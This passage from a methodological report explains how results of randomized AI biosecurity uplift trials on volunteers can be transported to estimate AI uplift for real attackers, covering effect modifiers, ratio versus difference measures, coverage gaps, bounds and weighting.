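Suppose that bench skill changes the uplift from AI. People with bench skill are also more likely to finish a degree, but the degree itself does nothing for success:

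AI access → success ← bench skill → degree

If the share of people with bench skill differs between attackers and volunteers, the square points to bench skill, and the analyst must adjust for it. But the two groups may be equally skilled, with attackers having fewer degrees only because more of them learned on the job. In that case, the square points to the degree, and the trial's average applies to attackers without adjustment.

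An analyst who adjusts anyway can make a correct estimate wrong. Suppose the uplift is 0.30 with bench skill and 0.10 without it. Half of the volunteers have a degree. Of those, 80 percent have bench skill, compared with 20 percent of the others. The uplift is therefore 0.26 among volunteers with a degree, 0.14 among the rest and 0.20 overall. Only 10 percent of attackers have a degree, but half of all attackers have bench skill, the same share as among volunteers, so their true uplift is also 0.20. Weighting the volunteer results to match the attackers' degree rate gives 0.10 × 0.26 + 0.90 × 0.14 = 0.152.

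The figure of 0.152 would be right if 80 percent of attackers with a degree and 20 percent of those without one had bench skill, the same rates as among the volunteers. Then only 26 percent of all attackers would have bench skill, not half. The degree records would be the same in either case. Pearl and Bareinboim work through the same problem with age and language skills in Los Angeles and New York, and conclude that choosing the formula requires causal knowledge that the statistics alone can't provide.

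A diagram of this kind doesn't show whether a trait changes the uplift or only raises the chance of success equally in both arms, because it has an arrow from the trait to success in either case. If steady hands add ten percentage points in both arms, an analyst following the diagram would make an adjustment that the difference between arms doesn't need. An analyst willing to assume that the ten points are constant can leave steady hands out.

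A new AI model or a harder task would put a square, which marks a difference between the populations, directly on success. Pearl and Bareinboim note that in the extreme case every variable has a square, and nothing learned in one population carries over to the other.

### Differences or ratios

Whether two groups have equal uplift depends on how the analyst measures it. In the constructed trial, the difference in success rates is 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 in strata A, B and C, while the ratio is 1.5, 1.375 and 1.6. Bench experience therefore strongly modifies the difference but barely modifies the ratio.

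The same thing happens in medicine. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of blood pressure drugs that cut the risk of stroke by 40% in patients with either mild or moderate hypertension. That meant about 6 fewer strokes per 1,000 patients with mild hypertension and 80 fewer per 1,000 with moderate hypertension.

The choice makes no difference if attackers with a given profile succeed without AI as often as the volunteers do. That seems unlikely when the attackers face a longer and harder task. Suppose they succeed only 2 percent of the time unaided. The analyst could carry over any of four overall results from the constructed trial:

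| What stays the same | Value in the trial | Attackers' success with AI | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | 0.1625 | 18.25% | 16.25 |
| Ratio of success rates | 1.42 | 2.8% | 0.8 |
| Ratio of odds (chance of success over chance of failure) | 1.93 | 3.8% | 1.8 |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.73 | 28% | 26 |

Data from the same 160 people therefore give an estimated uplift of either less than one point or 26 points, depending on a choice that many readers would never notice.

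An analyst has to choose whether to assume that the difference or the ratio carries over, because both do so only in special cases. Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson (2022) show this in *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions*. Suppose that, without AI, volunteers with some profile succeed at rate p and attackers with the same profile at rate q, and that AI multiplies both rates by r. The uplift is then (r − 1)p for volunteers and (r − 1)q for attackers. These are equal only if r is 1, meaning AI has no effect, or if p equals q. Epidemiologists tend to trust ratios more, according to Dahabreh and colleagues, who see no logical reason why ratios should be more stable in general and recommend deciding case by case.

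A ratio makes sense when success takes a chain of steps and AI helps with one of them. If AI raises the chance of passing that step from 50 to 71 percent, it multiplies the chance of completing the whole chain by 1.42, however unlikely the other steps are. This requires that AI doesn't affect the other steps and that success at each step is independent of success at the others. If AI multiplied the chance of passing each of three steps by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.9. The chain seems the more natural model for an attacker who also has to find materials and build a laboratory.

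Carrying over the difference means assuming that AI turns failure into success for the same share of people in both populations, about 16 in every 100. In a population where only 2 in 100 succeed unaided, another 16 would have to be just short of success, eight times as many as already succeed. That could happen if most attackers were stuck on the same missing piece of knowledge. The difference also can't carry over to a group that succeeds 90 percent of the time unaided, because its success rate can rise by at most 10 points.

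A respectable argument also supports the ratio of failure rates. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) develops a 1958 proposal by the biostatistician Mindel Sheps, who recommended comparing the proportions of people *without* the event when a treatment makes the event more common. Colnet and colleagues illustrate it with Russian roulette. The game kills one player in six, but only players who would otherwise have lived can add to the death toll. The ratio of survival rates is therefore always five sixths, while the difference in death rates shrinks as other causes of death become more common.

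For an uplift trial, the equivalent is that about 27 percent of the people who would fail without AI would succeed with it, whether they are volunteers or attackers. This requires that AI never makes anyone fail who would have succeeded without it, and that the chance of AI turning a person's failure into success is unrelated to their chance of succeeding unaided. Huitfeldt and colleagues call these strong assumptions. The Active Site transcripts give some reason to doubt the first, since the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

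Transported medical trials don't settle whether ratios or differences carry over better to a new population. *Extending Inferences from Randomized Controlled Trials to Target Populations* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 papers on transporting trial results. In one, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking the HIV drug efavirenz, the relative measure fell from 2.3 in the trials to 1.8 in the target population, while the difference in rates changed little, from 5.1 to 5.4. This favours differences, unlike the stroke example, but only weakly, because the estimates for the target population were very imprecise.

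The constructed trial can't settle this either, although its ratios look much steadier than its differences. The gap between the differences in strata A and C is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.28, so it could easily be due to chance. Also, the lowest unaided success rate in any stratum is 20 percent, far above 2 percent.

An analyst who applies the volunteers' ratios to attackers also needs the attackers' unaided success rate at each profile. If that rate is 2 percent in every stratum, the ratios give the trained mix an uplift of 1.0 point, compared with 23.5 points when the differences carry over. At 4 percent, the ratios give 2.1 points. Dahabreh and colleagues first work out this method for a target population that doesn't yet have the new treatment, like patients before a drug's approval. Some attackers presumably use chatbots already, so recent incidents would mix aided and unaided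 attempts. Older incidents avoid this problem, but they are few and out of date.

The transport formula weights differences by the share of attackers in each group, but ratios need weights that combine those shares with each group's unaided success rate. Odds ratios can't be averaged this way. In an example from Colnet and colleagues, the odds ratio is about 0.17 in both women and men but 0.26 in the two groups together. It is safer to calculate the attackers' success rates with and without AI first, then report the difference and the ratio along with the assumed unaided rate.

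### What data can test

The five assumptions differ in how far anyone can check them.

| Assumption | What data can show | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | How the draw took place, and whether recorded traits balance between the arms | Whether dropout has spoiled the comparison |
| No interference | Contact between volunteers in different arms | Whether attackers share what AI tells them |
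| Same treatment and outcome | How uplift changes with another model, safeguard or time limit, if someone runs that trial | Which conditions attackers will face |
| Positivity | The number of volunteers with each recorded profile | Coverage of traits that nobody recorded for attackers |
| Equal uplift given the recorded traits | Whether those traits change uplift among volunteers | Whether attackers with the same traits gain the same |

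Active Site did well on the assumptions that a trial team can control. An independent statistician assigned participants to arms using a public source of random numbers. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted occasionally using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures instead of dropping them.

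Equal uplift is the hardest assumption to test, because a direct test would need a randomized trial on attackers. Researchers can partly check the stronger version, in which attackers and volunteers with the same profile have the same success rates in both arms. Dahabreh and colleagues point out that this version implies equal results under the control treatment, which researchers can compare if they have outcomes from the target population. For the trained mix, the internet arm of the constructed trial implies an unaided success rate of 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50, or 44 percent. If incident records or expert estimates put the real figure near 2 percent, the stronger version is false for these profiles, and the analyst has to justify applying the trial's difference or ratio in success rates to attackers. Agreement between the two figures would be mildly reassuring, but the check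 covers only what attackers achieve without AI.

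## Choosing the traits to adjust for

The transport formula lets volunteers stand in for attackers with the same recorded traits, so the result depends on which traits the analyst uses. A trait needs to be in the weights if it changes the uplift and is also more common in one population than in the other. For a trait that people either have or lack, leaving it out shifts the estimate by:

(extra uplift of people with the trait) × (share of volunteers with it − share of attackers with it)

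If either factor is zero, so is the error.

In *Reweighting the RCT for generalization*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024) say an analyst can adjust either for every trait that differs between the populations or for every trait that changes the effect (an effect modifier). They call the first a natural approach and note that effect modifiers are harder to identify. But attackers probably differ from trial volunteers in dozens of ways, most of which nobody has recorded, so an analyst has to rely more on evidence about what changes uplift.

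### Evidence that traits change uplift

Hong and colleagues tested whether three traits changed the effect of AI in their trial. They could do this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. They measured AI's effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it. For each trait, the table gives their estimate of the factor that multiplies this ratio when the trait rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how much participants typically differ). A factor of 1 means that the trait doesn't change AI's effect.

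| Trait | Odds ratio multiplied by | 95 percent interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Prior AI experience | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |

None of these estimates is statistically significant, but the intervals include large effects. If the estimate for biology experience were exactly right, the average success rates in the two arms would imply an uplift of roughly 22 percentage points for someone one standard deviation below average experience, and 4 or 5 points for someone one standard deviation above. Experience would then be a very important effect modifier, and novices would gain more from the model, contrary to the suggestion that they gain less because they can't spot its mistakes.

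The tests also covered a narrow range of people. The median biology experience score was 3 out of 30 in one arm and 4 in the other, so the trial compared complete beginners with near-beginners. Everyone took the same course in using LLMs, which probably reduced the differences in AI skill.

Another weakness is that participants filled in the background surveys at the fifth session, after those in the AI arm had started using the models, and 127 of them took the reasoning test at the end of the study. AI access could have affected how people rated their experience with AI, or who stayed to take the test.

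Even a precise finding of no moderation would not have shown that a trait could be left out of the adjustment, because the tests used odds ratios and the transport formula uses differences in success rates. The odds of success nearly doubled with each standard deviation of nonverbal reasoning, so this trait could change the uplift in percentage points even if it didn't change AI's odds ratio.

A comparison of novices with experts would cover a much wider range of skill. An early attempt, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned half to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On written tasks scored out of 10, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts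 and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

The experts seem to have gained more, but they also used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from expertise and how much from the model. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups, partly because the students were more educated and experienced than intended. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is far behind current models.

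*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is more recent and found much larger gains, but it doesn't report uplift for experts because they worked without AI. Novices with AI outscored the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question, on three of the four tests with expert results. This suggests that AI can make up for a lack of training on such questions, but experts might have gained just as much from it. Ten of the novices had no technical background and 47 did, but the two groups did different tasks, so comparing their uplift wouldn't isolate the effect of background either.

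### How large a difference a trial can detect

Finding an effect modifier takes far more people than finding an average effect, because the analyst has to compare two uncertain uplifts. When success rates are near 50 percent, the standard error of an uplift from *n* people, half of them in each arm, is about 1/√*n*, or 0.079 for 160 people.

Splitting the same people into two equal groups, such as those with and without AI experience, leaves 80 people in each. Each group's uplift then has a standard error of 0.112. The standard error of the difference between the two uplifts is √(0.112² + 0.112²), or 0.158, twice that of the overall uplift.

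The trial has an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the usual 0.05 threshold when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. That is 22 points for the overall uplift and 44 points for a difference between two groups' uplifts. If AI really added 10 points for one group and 20 for the other, the trial would have about a 10 percent chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take around 3,100 participants.

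Unequal group sizes make this worse. If the uplifts in strata A and C truly differed by 20 points, the difference would be statistically significant in only about one in nine runs of the constructed trial.

Hong and colleagues calculated that about 150 participants would give them a 90 percent chance of detecting a gain of 21.6 points on their main outcome. They would have needed about four times as many, or 600, for the same chance of detecting a 21.6-point difference in uplift between two groups of equal size. Based on their interval for biology experience, if each standard deviation of experience truly multiplied AI's odds ratio by 0.68, the result would have been significant only about one time in five. For an 80 percent chance, each standard deviation would have had to multiply or divide the odds ratio by about 2.7.

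Testing every trait and adjusting only for the significant ones is therefore a bad idea. In the 160-person example, the estimated difference between two equal-sized groups must exceed 31 points to be significant, so a true difference of 10 points would reach significance only if the trial overestimated it at least threefold. Most real effect modifiers would be left out, and the estimated effects of the few that were kept would tend to be exaggerated. When it is unclear whether a trait is an effect modifier, Nguyen and colleagues recommend treating it as one, since trials usually lack the power to rule it out.

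### The cost of adjusting for too much

Taken to its limit, that advice would put every available trait in the weights, and some guidance does recommend using as many as possible. Colnet and colleagues show what this can cost. If a trait differs between the populations but doesn't change the effect, adjusting for it removes no bias and makes the estimate less precise. When the trait is unrelated to those already in the weights, the variance (the square of the standard error) is multiplied by:

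sum over the trait's values of (attackers' share)² ÷ (volunteers' share)

Suppose that half of the volunteers and 90 percent of the attackers are men, and that sex has no effect on uplift. Adjusting for sex would then multiply the variance of the estimate by 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64. The standard error in the constructed trial would rise from 7.6 points to 9.7.

The formula strictly applies only to very large trials with an even larger sample from the target population. But Colnet and colleagues simulated trials of 150 people, about the size of the largest laboratory uplift trial, and the loss of precision closely matched the formula.

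Adjusting for a trait that changes the effect but is equally common in both populations can improve precision by removing chance imbalances between the arms, though it isn't needed to remove bias. In the constructed trial, the overall uplift has a standard error of 7.8 points if the analyst ignores the strata, and 7.6 if the analyst calculates uplift within strata and weights them by the volunteers' own shares. The gain would be larger for a trait that predicted success more strongly.

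This benefit also depends on having enough people in each group. Three strata, two sexes and two levels of AI experience make 12 combinations. Stratum C has 20 volunteers, so each of its four combinations would have five people on average, with two or three in each arm. Some combinations could easily have nobody in one arm.

Whether to include a doubtful trait depends on how much bias leaving it out might cause. In the example with sex, adjusting raises the standard error from 7.6 to 9.7 points, so it reduces the typical total error only if it removes a bias of more than about 6 points (√(9.7² − 7.6²)). Since the share of men differs by 40 points between the trial and the modeled attackers, AI's uplift would have to differ between men and women by about 15 points to cause a bias that large.

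That calculation treats bias and noise as equally bad, but bias is arguably more worrying because a confidence interval shows the noise and not the bias from omitting a trait. Even so, a 15-point difference between men and women seems unlikely without a specific reason to expect it.

For a laboratory trial, bench skill and skill with AI seem the best candidates, because both could affect uplift and could differ between volunteers and attackers. Age and sex should not be included just because they are easy to record. The analyst should choose the traits before seeing the results, using earlier trials and knowledge of the task, and then show how the estimate changes when a doubtful trait is added or removed.

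### Traits that trials don't record well

Attackers and volunteers are likely to differ in intent, persistence, risk tolerance, secrecy and freedom to spend months on a project. Hong and colleagues gave participants questionnaires about confidence in their own abilities and about perfectionism, but these traits are at best loosely related to persistence, and nobody has such scores for attackers. Participants also had to be available for all eight weeks, so the trial can't show how uplift differs for people with less free time.

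An analyst can still work out how much an unrecorded trait would matter. Take persistence, and suppose that among people with the same recorded traits, AI's uplift is *u* for those who aren't persistent and *u* + *d* for those who are. If *v* is the persistent share of volunteers and *a* is the persistent share of attackers, then:

volunteers' uplift = *u* + *d* × *v*

attackers' uplift = *u* + *d* × *a*

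error in the estimate = *d* × (*v* − *a*)

If persistence adds 0.20 to uplift, and 30 percent of volunteers and 80 percent of attackers are persistent, the error is 0.20 × (0.30 − 0.80) = −0.10. The estimate is 10 percentage points too low, so the figure for the trained mix should be 0.335, not 0.235.

The 30 percent here has to be the persistent share among volunteers after weighting, which may differ from the share in the original sample. Suppose that 20 percent of volunteers in stratum A are persistent, 25 percent in B and 70 percent in C, which comes to 30 percent of the sample. The trained mix gives most of the weight to C, which raises the persistent share to 51.5 percent. The error is then 0.20 × (0.515 − 0.80), or about −0.06. Weighting on bench experience has already corrected for part of the difference in persistence. Nguyen and colleagues observed this kind of partial correction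 in simulations where a recorded and an unrecorded modifier were positively correlated and changed the effect in the same direction.

One proposed procedure handles modifiers that researchers record in the trial but not in the target population. The analyst estimates from the trial how the effect changes with the trait, chooses a plausible range for the trait's average in the target population, and calculates the effect at both ends. Readers can then pick the value they believe from a plot of the results with confidence limits. For uplift, this would mean measuring persistence before the trial starts and assuming only how common it is among attackers. If nobody measures persistence in the trial, the analyst also has to assume how the effect changes with it.

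The next table does this for the trained mix, assuming that 30 percent of the weighted volunteers are persistent. It includes a negative value because persistence could also reduce uplift, if people who keep trying eventually succeed without AI.

| Persistent share of attackers | Persistence lowers uplift by 0.10 | Raises it by 0.10 | Raises it by 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 0.225 | 0.245 | 0.255 |
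| 60 percent | 0.205 | 0.265 | 0.295 |
| 80 percent | 0.185 | 0.285 | 0.335 |

The corrected estimate runs from 0.185 to 0.335, and each entry also has sampling error. A developer that has decided to act at an uplift of 0.30 can also calculate the correction needed to reach that threshold, which is 0.065 for the estimate of 0.235. If 80 percent of attackers are persistent, persistence would have to add at least 0.13 to uplift to produce that correction. It is easier to debate whether 0.13 is plausible than whether volunteers are "like" attackers.

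The range in such a table is useful only if there are good reasons for it. The Active Site results weakly suggest that AI helps persistent people more. Among participants who met the attendance requirement, 51 of 64 succeeded at cell culture with AI and 40 of 64 without it, an uplift of 17 points. Subtracting these from the full totals leaves those who left early or missed too many sessions, of whom 2 of 13 succeeded with AI and 2 of 12 without it, so AI made essentially no difference for them. This makes sense, since people who stop coming can't get much help from a chatbot. But this second group has only 25 people, and attendance, like any persistence shown during the trial, can't be used in the weights.

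Biases from several unrecorded traits can also add up. If five traits each biased the estimate by 5 points in the same direction, the total bias would be 25 points, more than the estimate. Varying one trait at a time would miss this, so at least one scenario should vary several traits together, especially those likely to occur in the same people, such as persistence and free time.

### Pay and long trials as substitutes for motive

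Researchers could try to reduce the difference in motivation instead of guessing at its effect. The hourly pay and completion bonus that Hong and colleagues offered may have raised attendance, which averaged 37 of the 39 sessions. But participants can attend without making much effort, and their use of the AI models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process).

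Participants who used the models more did not clearly do better at cell culture. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each additional standard deviation of use (interval 0.71 to 2.73). This is only weak evidence against a large benefit from extra effort, especially because struggling participants may have asked more questions.

Longer sessions alone may not help much either. OpenAI gave participants five hours, but the median was about three, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. Most people stopped when they thought they had done enough. An attacker who needs the result to work might have spent the other two hours checking it.

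Paying for success gives volunteers a reason to keep going, but it also gives people in the internet arm a reason to use AI secretly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* notes that most people doing the written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no performance bonus, so they had little reason to cheat. They also had less reason to try hard. A trial that offers a large bonus needs good monitoring, because cheating in the internet arm would make the uplift look smaller.

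A better use of incentives might be to randomly assign both the size of the bonus and access to AI. Comparing uplift between people offered a large bonus and people offered a small one would test whether stronger motivation changes it. Like any other search for effect modifiers, this needs a large sample, and 160 people would be enough to detect only a difference in uplift of about 44 points or more. The result would still give the analyst some evidence about the extra uplift in the error formula, which is otherwise a guess.

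Cash bonuses also only partly reproduce an attacker's motives. Participants earn a bonus for succeeding at a defined task by a known date, while an attacker may work for months without knowing whether the plan is feasible. And a paid volunteer with the researchers' permission has no reason to hide questions from an AI company, so analysts would still have to assume a range for the effect of secrecy.

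## Attacker profiles that no volunteer resembles

The traits the analyst chooses may define some attacker profiles that no volunteer matches, in which case the positivity assumption fails. Weighting can make a volunteer count for more, but it can't supply a result for a kind of person who never did the task.

Degtiar and Rose define positivity in terms of effect modifiers, so a gap matters only if the trait behind it changes the uplift. For example, a trial doesn't need volunteers over 60 if age doesn't affect how much people gain from AI. For transported results, they also ask that every profile in either population also appear in the other. That seems stricter than necessary here, because an analyst can give zero weight to volunteers whom no attacker resembles.

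### Gaps by rule and gaps by chance

A profile can be missing because the trial's rules excluded it (a structural gap) or because nobody with that profile happened to join. The Active Site trial probably has both kinds of gap. Its two-week limit on bench experience excluded experienced laboratory workers.

People with doctorates, such as physicists or historians, were eligible as long as they lacked that experience. But of the 146 participants whose education Hong and colleagues list, none had a doctorate. When none of *n* people has a trait, the 95 percent upper bound on the trait's share of the pool they came from is about 3/*n*, which here is about 2 percent.

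A bigger trial might therefore have included a few people with doctorates, but probably not many. Few people with full-time research jobs could have kept to the eight-week schedule, so it may have excluded them almost as effectively as a written rule.

Chance gaps are common in trials of this size, especially because uplift is a difference between arms, so each profile has to occur in both. Suppose that 2 percent of the people willing to join a 160-person trial have a certain profile. Each arm of 80 then has a 20 percent chance (0.98⁸⁰) of containing none of them, and there is a 36 percent chance that at least one arm has none. Recruiting more people can fix a chance gap, but a structural gap needs a trial with different rules or an assumption about the missing people.

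### Who has taken part in uplift trials

The published trials show how wide these gaps are. Besides Active Site's trial, they include a pilot at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory and a computer-based study of novices by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Two more date from the second half of 2026. Gupta and colleagues studied 527 participants, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how much two AI models, Beam and Kimi K3, help novices plan the reconstruction of a virus.

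| Trial | Participants | Who they were | Profiles missing by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | 153 | 81 percent undergraduates; mean age 24.0 without AI and 23.1 with it; no known doctorates | Minors; people with over two weeks of relevant bench experience |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Scale AI and SecureBio) | 57 | 10 mostly from the humanities and social sciences; 47 with a technical background and Python experience | People experienced in complex biological experiments |
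| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Los Alamos) | 10 | Employees of the laboratory | People with wet-lab experience; anyone not on the staff |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology tasks | 139 of the 527 | People with some college biology | People with no relevant course; people with a biology degree |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 | Novices, ten for each model | People above novice level |

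All five trials studied novices. The radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology from Zhang's taxonomy would have been ineligible for a biological task in any of the first four, and would hardly count as a novice in the fifth. OpenAI's 2024 trial included 50 biologists with doctorates, but it tested written answers. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of AI uplift among experienced people.

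Education shows a similar gap. Binder's records of attackers include people with postgraduate education and a few who never finished high school. In the Active Site trial, 7 of 146 participants had a master's degree and all had finished high school. The gap matters if education changes uplift.

Recruiting more volunteers doesn't add the missing profiles if the eligibility rules stay the same. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered, but the biology tasks excluded anyone who hadn't taken a college course in the subject. The nuclear tasks were open to people with no scientific education but excluded anyone who had completed more than two courses in nuclear science.

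A profile can also be missing from one task and present in another. Pooling all 57 people in the Scale AI and SecureBio study gives a sample with both technical and non-technical backgrounds, but no single task has results from both groups.

Los Alamos's researchers say that varied participants are desirable but require much larger samples. With ten people, nearly every profile is missing. In the Beam comparison, 17 of the 20 participants also scored zero, leaving too few successes to show how one kind of novice differs from another. The comparison has no internet-only arm, so it measures the difference between two models rather than uplift over the internet.

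### Checks to make before weighting

To illustrate how to look for a gap, suppose the constructed trial had admitted nobody with more than a year of bench experience, but a quarter of attackers (group D) have more than that. The other three quarters follow the trained mix, so strata A, B and C make up 7.5, 22.5 and 45 percent of all attackers.

The analyst should start with a cross-tabulation, a table that counts the volunteers in each arm for every attacker profile. For comparison, the analyst lists 160 imaginary attackers, with profiles in the assumed proportions.

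| Profile | Volunteers without AI | Volunteers with AI | Imaginary attackers | Participation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no science study | 10 | 10 | 12 | 0.63 |
| B: science study, no bench work | 60 | 60 | 36 | 0.77 |
| C: up to a year of bench work | 10 | 10 | 72 | 0.22 |
| D: more than a year | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The two zeros in the last row show the gap. The table has to cover combinations of traits, because a trial could include people with bench experience and people skilled with AI but nobody with both. The table also depends on how the researchers classify people. Hong and colleagues describe 18 percent of their participants as coming from the humanities or other disciplines, but their table of fields lists only nine people, or 6 percent, outside science and engineering. An analyst who needs a stratum like A would have to find out which count fits its definition.

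A table covering many traits has too many rows to read, and participation scores become useful. A participation score is the chance that someone with a given profile, picked from the combined list of volunteers and attackers, is a volunteer. For stratum A, it is 20 ÷ (20 + 12), or 0.63. A longer imaginary list would lower every score except the zero, so a score means little by itself. The scores matter for showing whether some attackers score lower than every volunteer.

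Analysts usually estimate these scores with logistic regression, a model that turns a person's traits into a probability. If they code experience as a number from 0 for group A to 3 for group D, the model gives group D a score of about 0.06, even though no volunteer is in that group. Checking for scores of exactly zero would therefore miss the gap, but comparing the ranges of scores would reveal it, because no volunteer scores below about 0.27.

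The third check is an overlap index. The statistician Elizabeth Tipton proposed one for judging how well the results of education experiments generalize. It adds up one term for each profile, or for each band of participation scores:

index = sum over profiles of √(volunteers' share × attackers' share)

The index is 1 if the two sets of shares are identical and 0 if they have no profile in common. In the example with group D, it is:

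√(0.125 × 0.075) + √(0.75 × 0.225) + √(0.125 × 0.45) + √(0 × 0.25) = 0.74

This number is a poor test of positivity because a trial with a gap in coverage can score higher than one without. If a trial had no volunteers resembling a quarter of the attackers but matched the other three quarters perfectly, its index would be √0.75, or 0.87. The index for the original trained mix is 0.86, even though the constructed trial has volunteers in every stratum.

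The index also doesn't depend on uplift. The novice and trained mixes both score 0.86, because strata A and C are the same size in the trial, but their estimated uplifts are 0.135 and 0.235. Degtiar and Rose make a similar criticism of most methods for comparing populations, and advise analysts to also check whether the differences they find are associated with differences in the effect.

Tipton's index normally compares a sample with data on a real population. When the attackers' shares are assumptions, it compares the sample with the analyst's own guess, so a high value shows only that the trial fits that guess. The analyst can also raise the index by using coarser profiles. Merging D into C raises it from 0.74 to 0.80 and removes the zeros from the cross-tabulation, but the trial still has no volunteers with more than a year of bench experience. For an uplift trial, the cross-tabulation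 is more useful than the index, which is at best a rough summary to report next to it.

### Why software may not warn

An analyst who skips these checks may never notice the gap. Weighting software assigns weights to volunteers, and group D has no volunteers, so its 25 percent share drops out of the calculation. Many programs then rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. This restores the trained mix, and the output of 0.235 is labeled as applying to all attackers.

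A program that doesn't rescale gives 0.75 × 0.235, or 0.176, which assumes that AI gives the missing quarter no uplift. Merging D into C gives 0.251, which assumes that experienced attackers gain the same 0.30 as people with a little bench work. Each of these figures depends on an assumption about group D, but the calculations may run without an error message because every step is valid arithmetic.

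### Four responses to the same gap

The most cautious response is to report an uplift of 0.235 for the three quarters of attackers whom the volunteers resemble, and no figure for the rest. Medical researchers often similarly limit a conclusion to patients who would have qualified for the trial.

This restriction is defensible when the decision concerns only the people covered, such as the lightly trained people Gupta and colleagues chose to focus on. It is much less satisfactory when the missing people are the main worry. Experienced attackers, for example, may be a quarter of the total but account for most of the successful attacks. A report should therefore state the restriction in the same sentence as the estimate, or readers will assume that 0.235 applies to all attackers.

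The second response is to calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that the overall uplift could have. Success rates run from 0 to 1, so the uplift in group D can't be below −1 (everyone succeeds without AI and nobody with it) or above 1. If *m* is the uplift in the missing group, then:

uplift for all attackers = 0.75 × 0.235 + 0.25 × *m*

Setting *m* to −1 and then to 1 gives bounds of −0.07 and 0.43. Economists have long used bounds of this kind for missing data. The bounds require no assumption about the missing group, but they depend on the 25 percent share and on the estimate of 0.235 for everyone else. They don't include the sampling error in that estimate, which has to be added.

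The distance between the bounds is always twice the missing share, or 50 points here. That is too wide for most decisions, since it leaves open whether AI helps attackers on average. With 5 percent of attackers missing, the distance would be 10 points, and an analyst could reasonably stop at the bounds.

Narrowing the bounds requires some knowledge of the missing group. Suppose a few experienced laboratory workers try the trial's task without AI, and at least 70 percent succeed. AI can then raise such people's success rate by at most 30 percentage points, because the rate can't exceed 100 percent. If the analyst also assumes that AI doesn't lower their success rate on average, *m* lies between 0 and 0.30, and the uplift for all attackers is between 0.18 and 0.25.

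This third response seems the best of the four for most uplift trials, provided the limits are based on more than the analyst's intuition. In the example, researchers could measure the basis for the upper limit fairly cheaply, because doing so needs no AI arm. The lower limit is weaker because models sometimes give wrong advice, as they did in the Active Site trial, and an expert who follows it could do worse than one who didn't consult a model. If experienced people lost 10 points on average, the overall figure would fall to 0.15.

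An analyst can also calculate how large group D's uplift would have to be for the average over all attackers to reach a given threshold. For a threshold of 0.30, it would have to be (0.30 − 0.176) ÷ 0.25, or about 0.50. That is impossible if 70 percent of the group succeed without AI, because their uplift could then be at most 0.30, so a developer with this threshold would not need to know the exact value of *m*. For a threshold of 0.20, an *m* of 0.10 would be enough, so the value of *m* could determine whether the average crosses the threshold.

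The fourth response is to predict the missing group's results with a regression model. In each arm, the analyst fits success rates to experience level and extends the pattern to group D. Degtiar and Rose note that such assumptions about how smoothly results change with traits can take the place of positivity. The calculation below again treats levels A to D as equally spaced. It uses three common shapes to predict group D's results and keeps the trial's figure of 0.235 for the other attackers.

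| Shape of the model | D's success without AI | D's success with AI | D's uplift | Uplift for all attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 69% | 105% | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Curve through all three strata | 50% | 105% | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 70% | 92% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The same 160 people give an uplift for group D of between 0.22 and 0.55, depending on the shape the model assumes, and the trial had no volunteers in that group to test the assumption. The first two models predict that 105 percent of experienced people would succeed with AI, which is impossible. A program that prints only the difference between arms would hide this error, because an uplift of 0.36 looks ordinary.

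Logistic regression can't produce impossible rates, so it is a better choice for success-or-failure outcomes, but its prediction for group D could still be wrong. Experienced people might already know everything they could learn from the AI model, or they might be the only ones able to use its most advanced advice. The data from strata A, B and C can't show which is true.

The usual margin of error doesn't cover this uncertainty either. For the straight line, the standard error of group D's uplift is about 31 points, but that assumes the line is right. This error grows with distance from the volunteers, so it is much larger for D than for people near the middle of the sample.

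Regression is easier to defend when the missing profile lies between profiles in the trial. If stratum B had been empty, a line from A to C would have predicted an uplift of 0.20 for it, compared with 0.15 in the full trial. The prediction could be badly wrong only if people in the middle differed sharply from those on both sides. For a group beyond the edge of the data, like D, an analyst should show results for several curve shapes, label them as scenarios, and discard any that conflict with what is known about the group. The straight line should be discarded because it gives D a 69 percent success rate without AI and a 36-point gain with it, which total more than 100 percent.

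## Calculating the weights

The analyst can calculate the weights when every attacker profile has volunteers in both arms. The calculation is simple arithmetic for three strata, but it requires a statistical model when there are many traits and some are continuous. A model of the wrong form changes the result.

### Post-stratification

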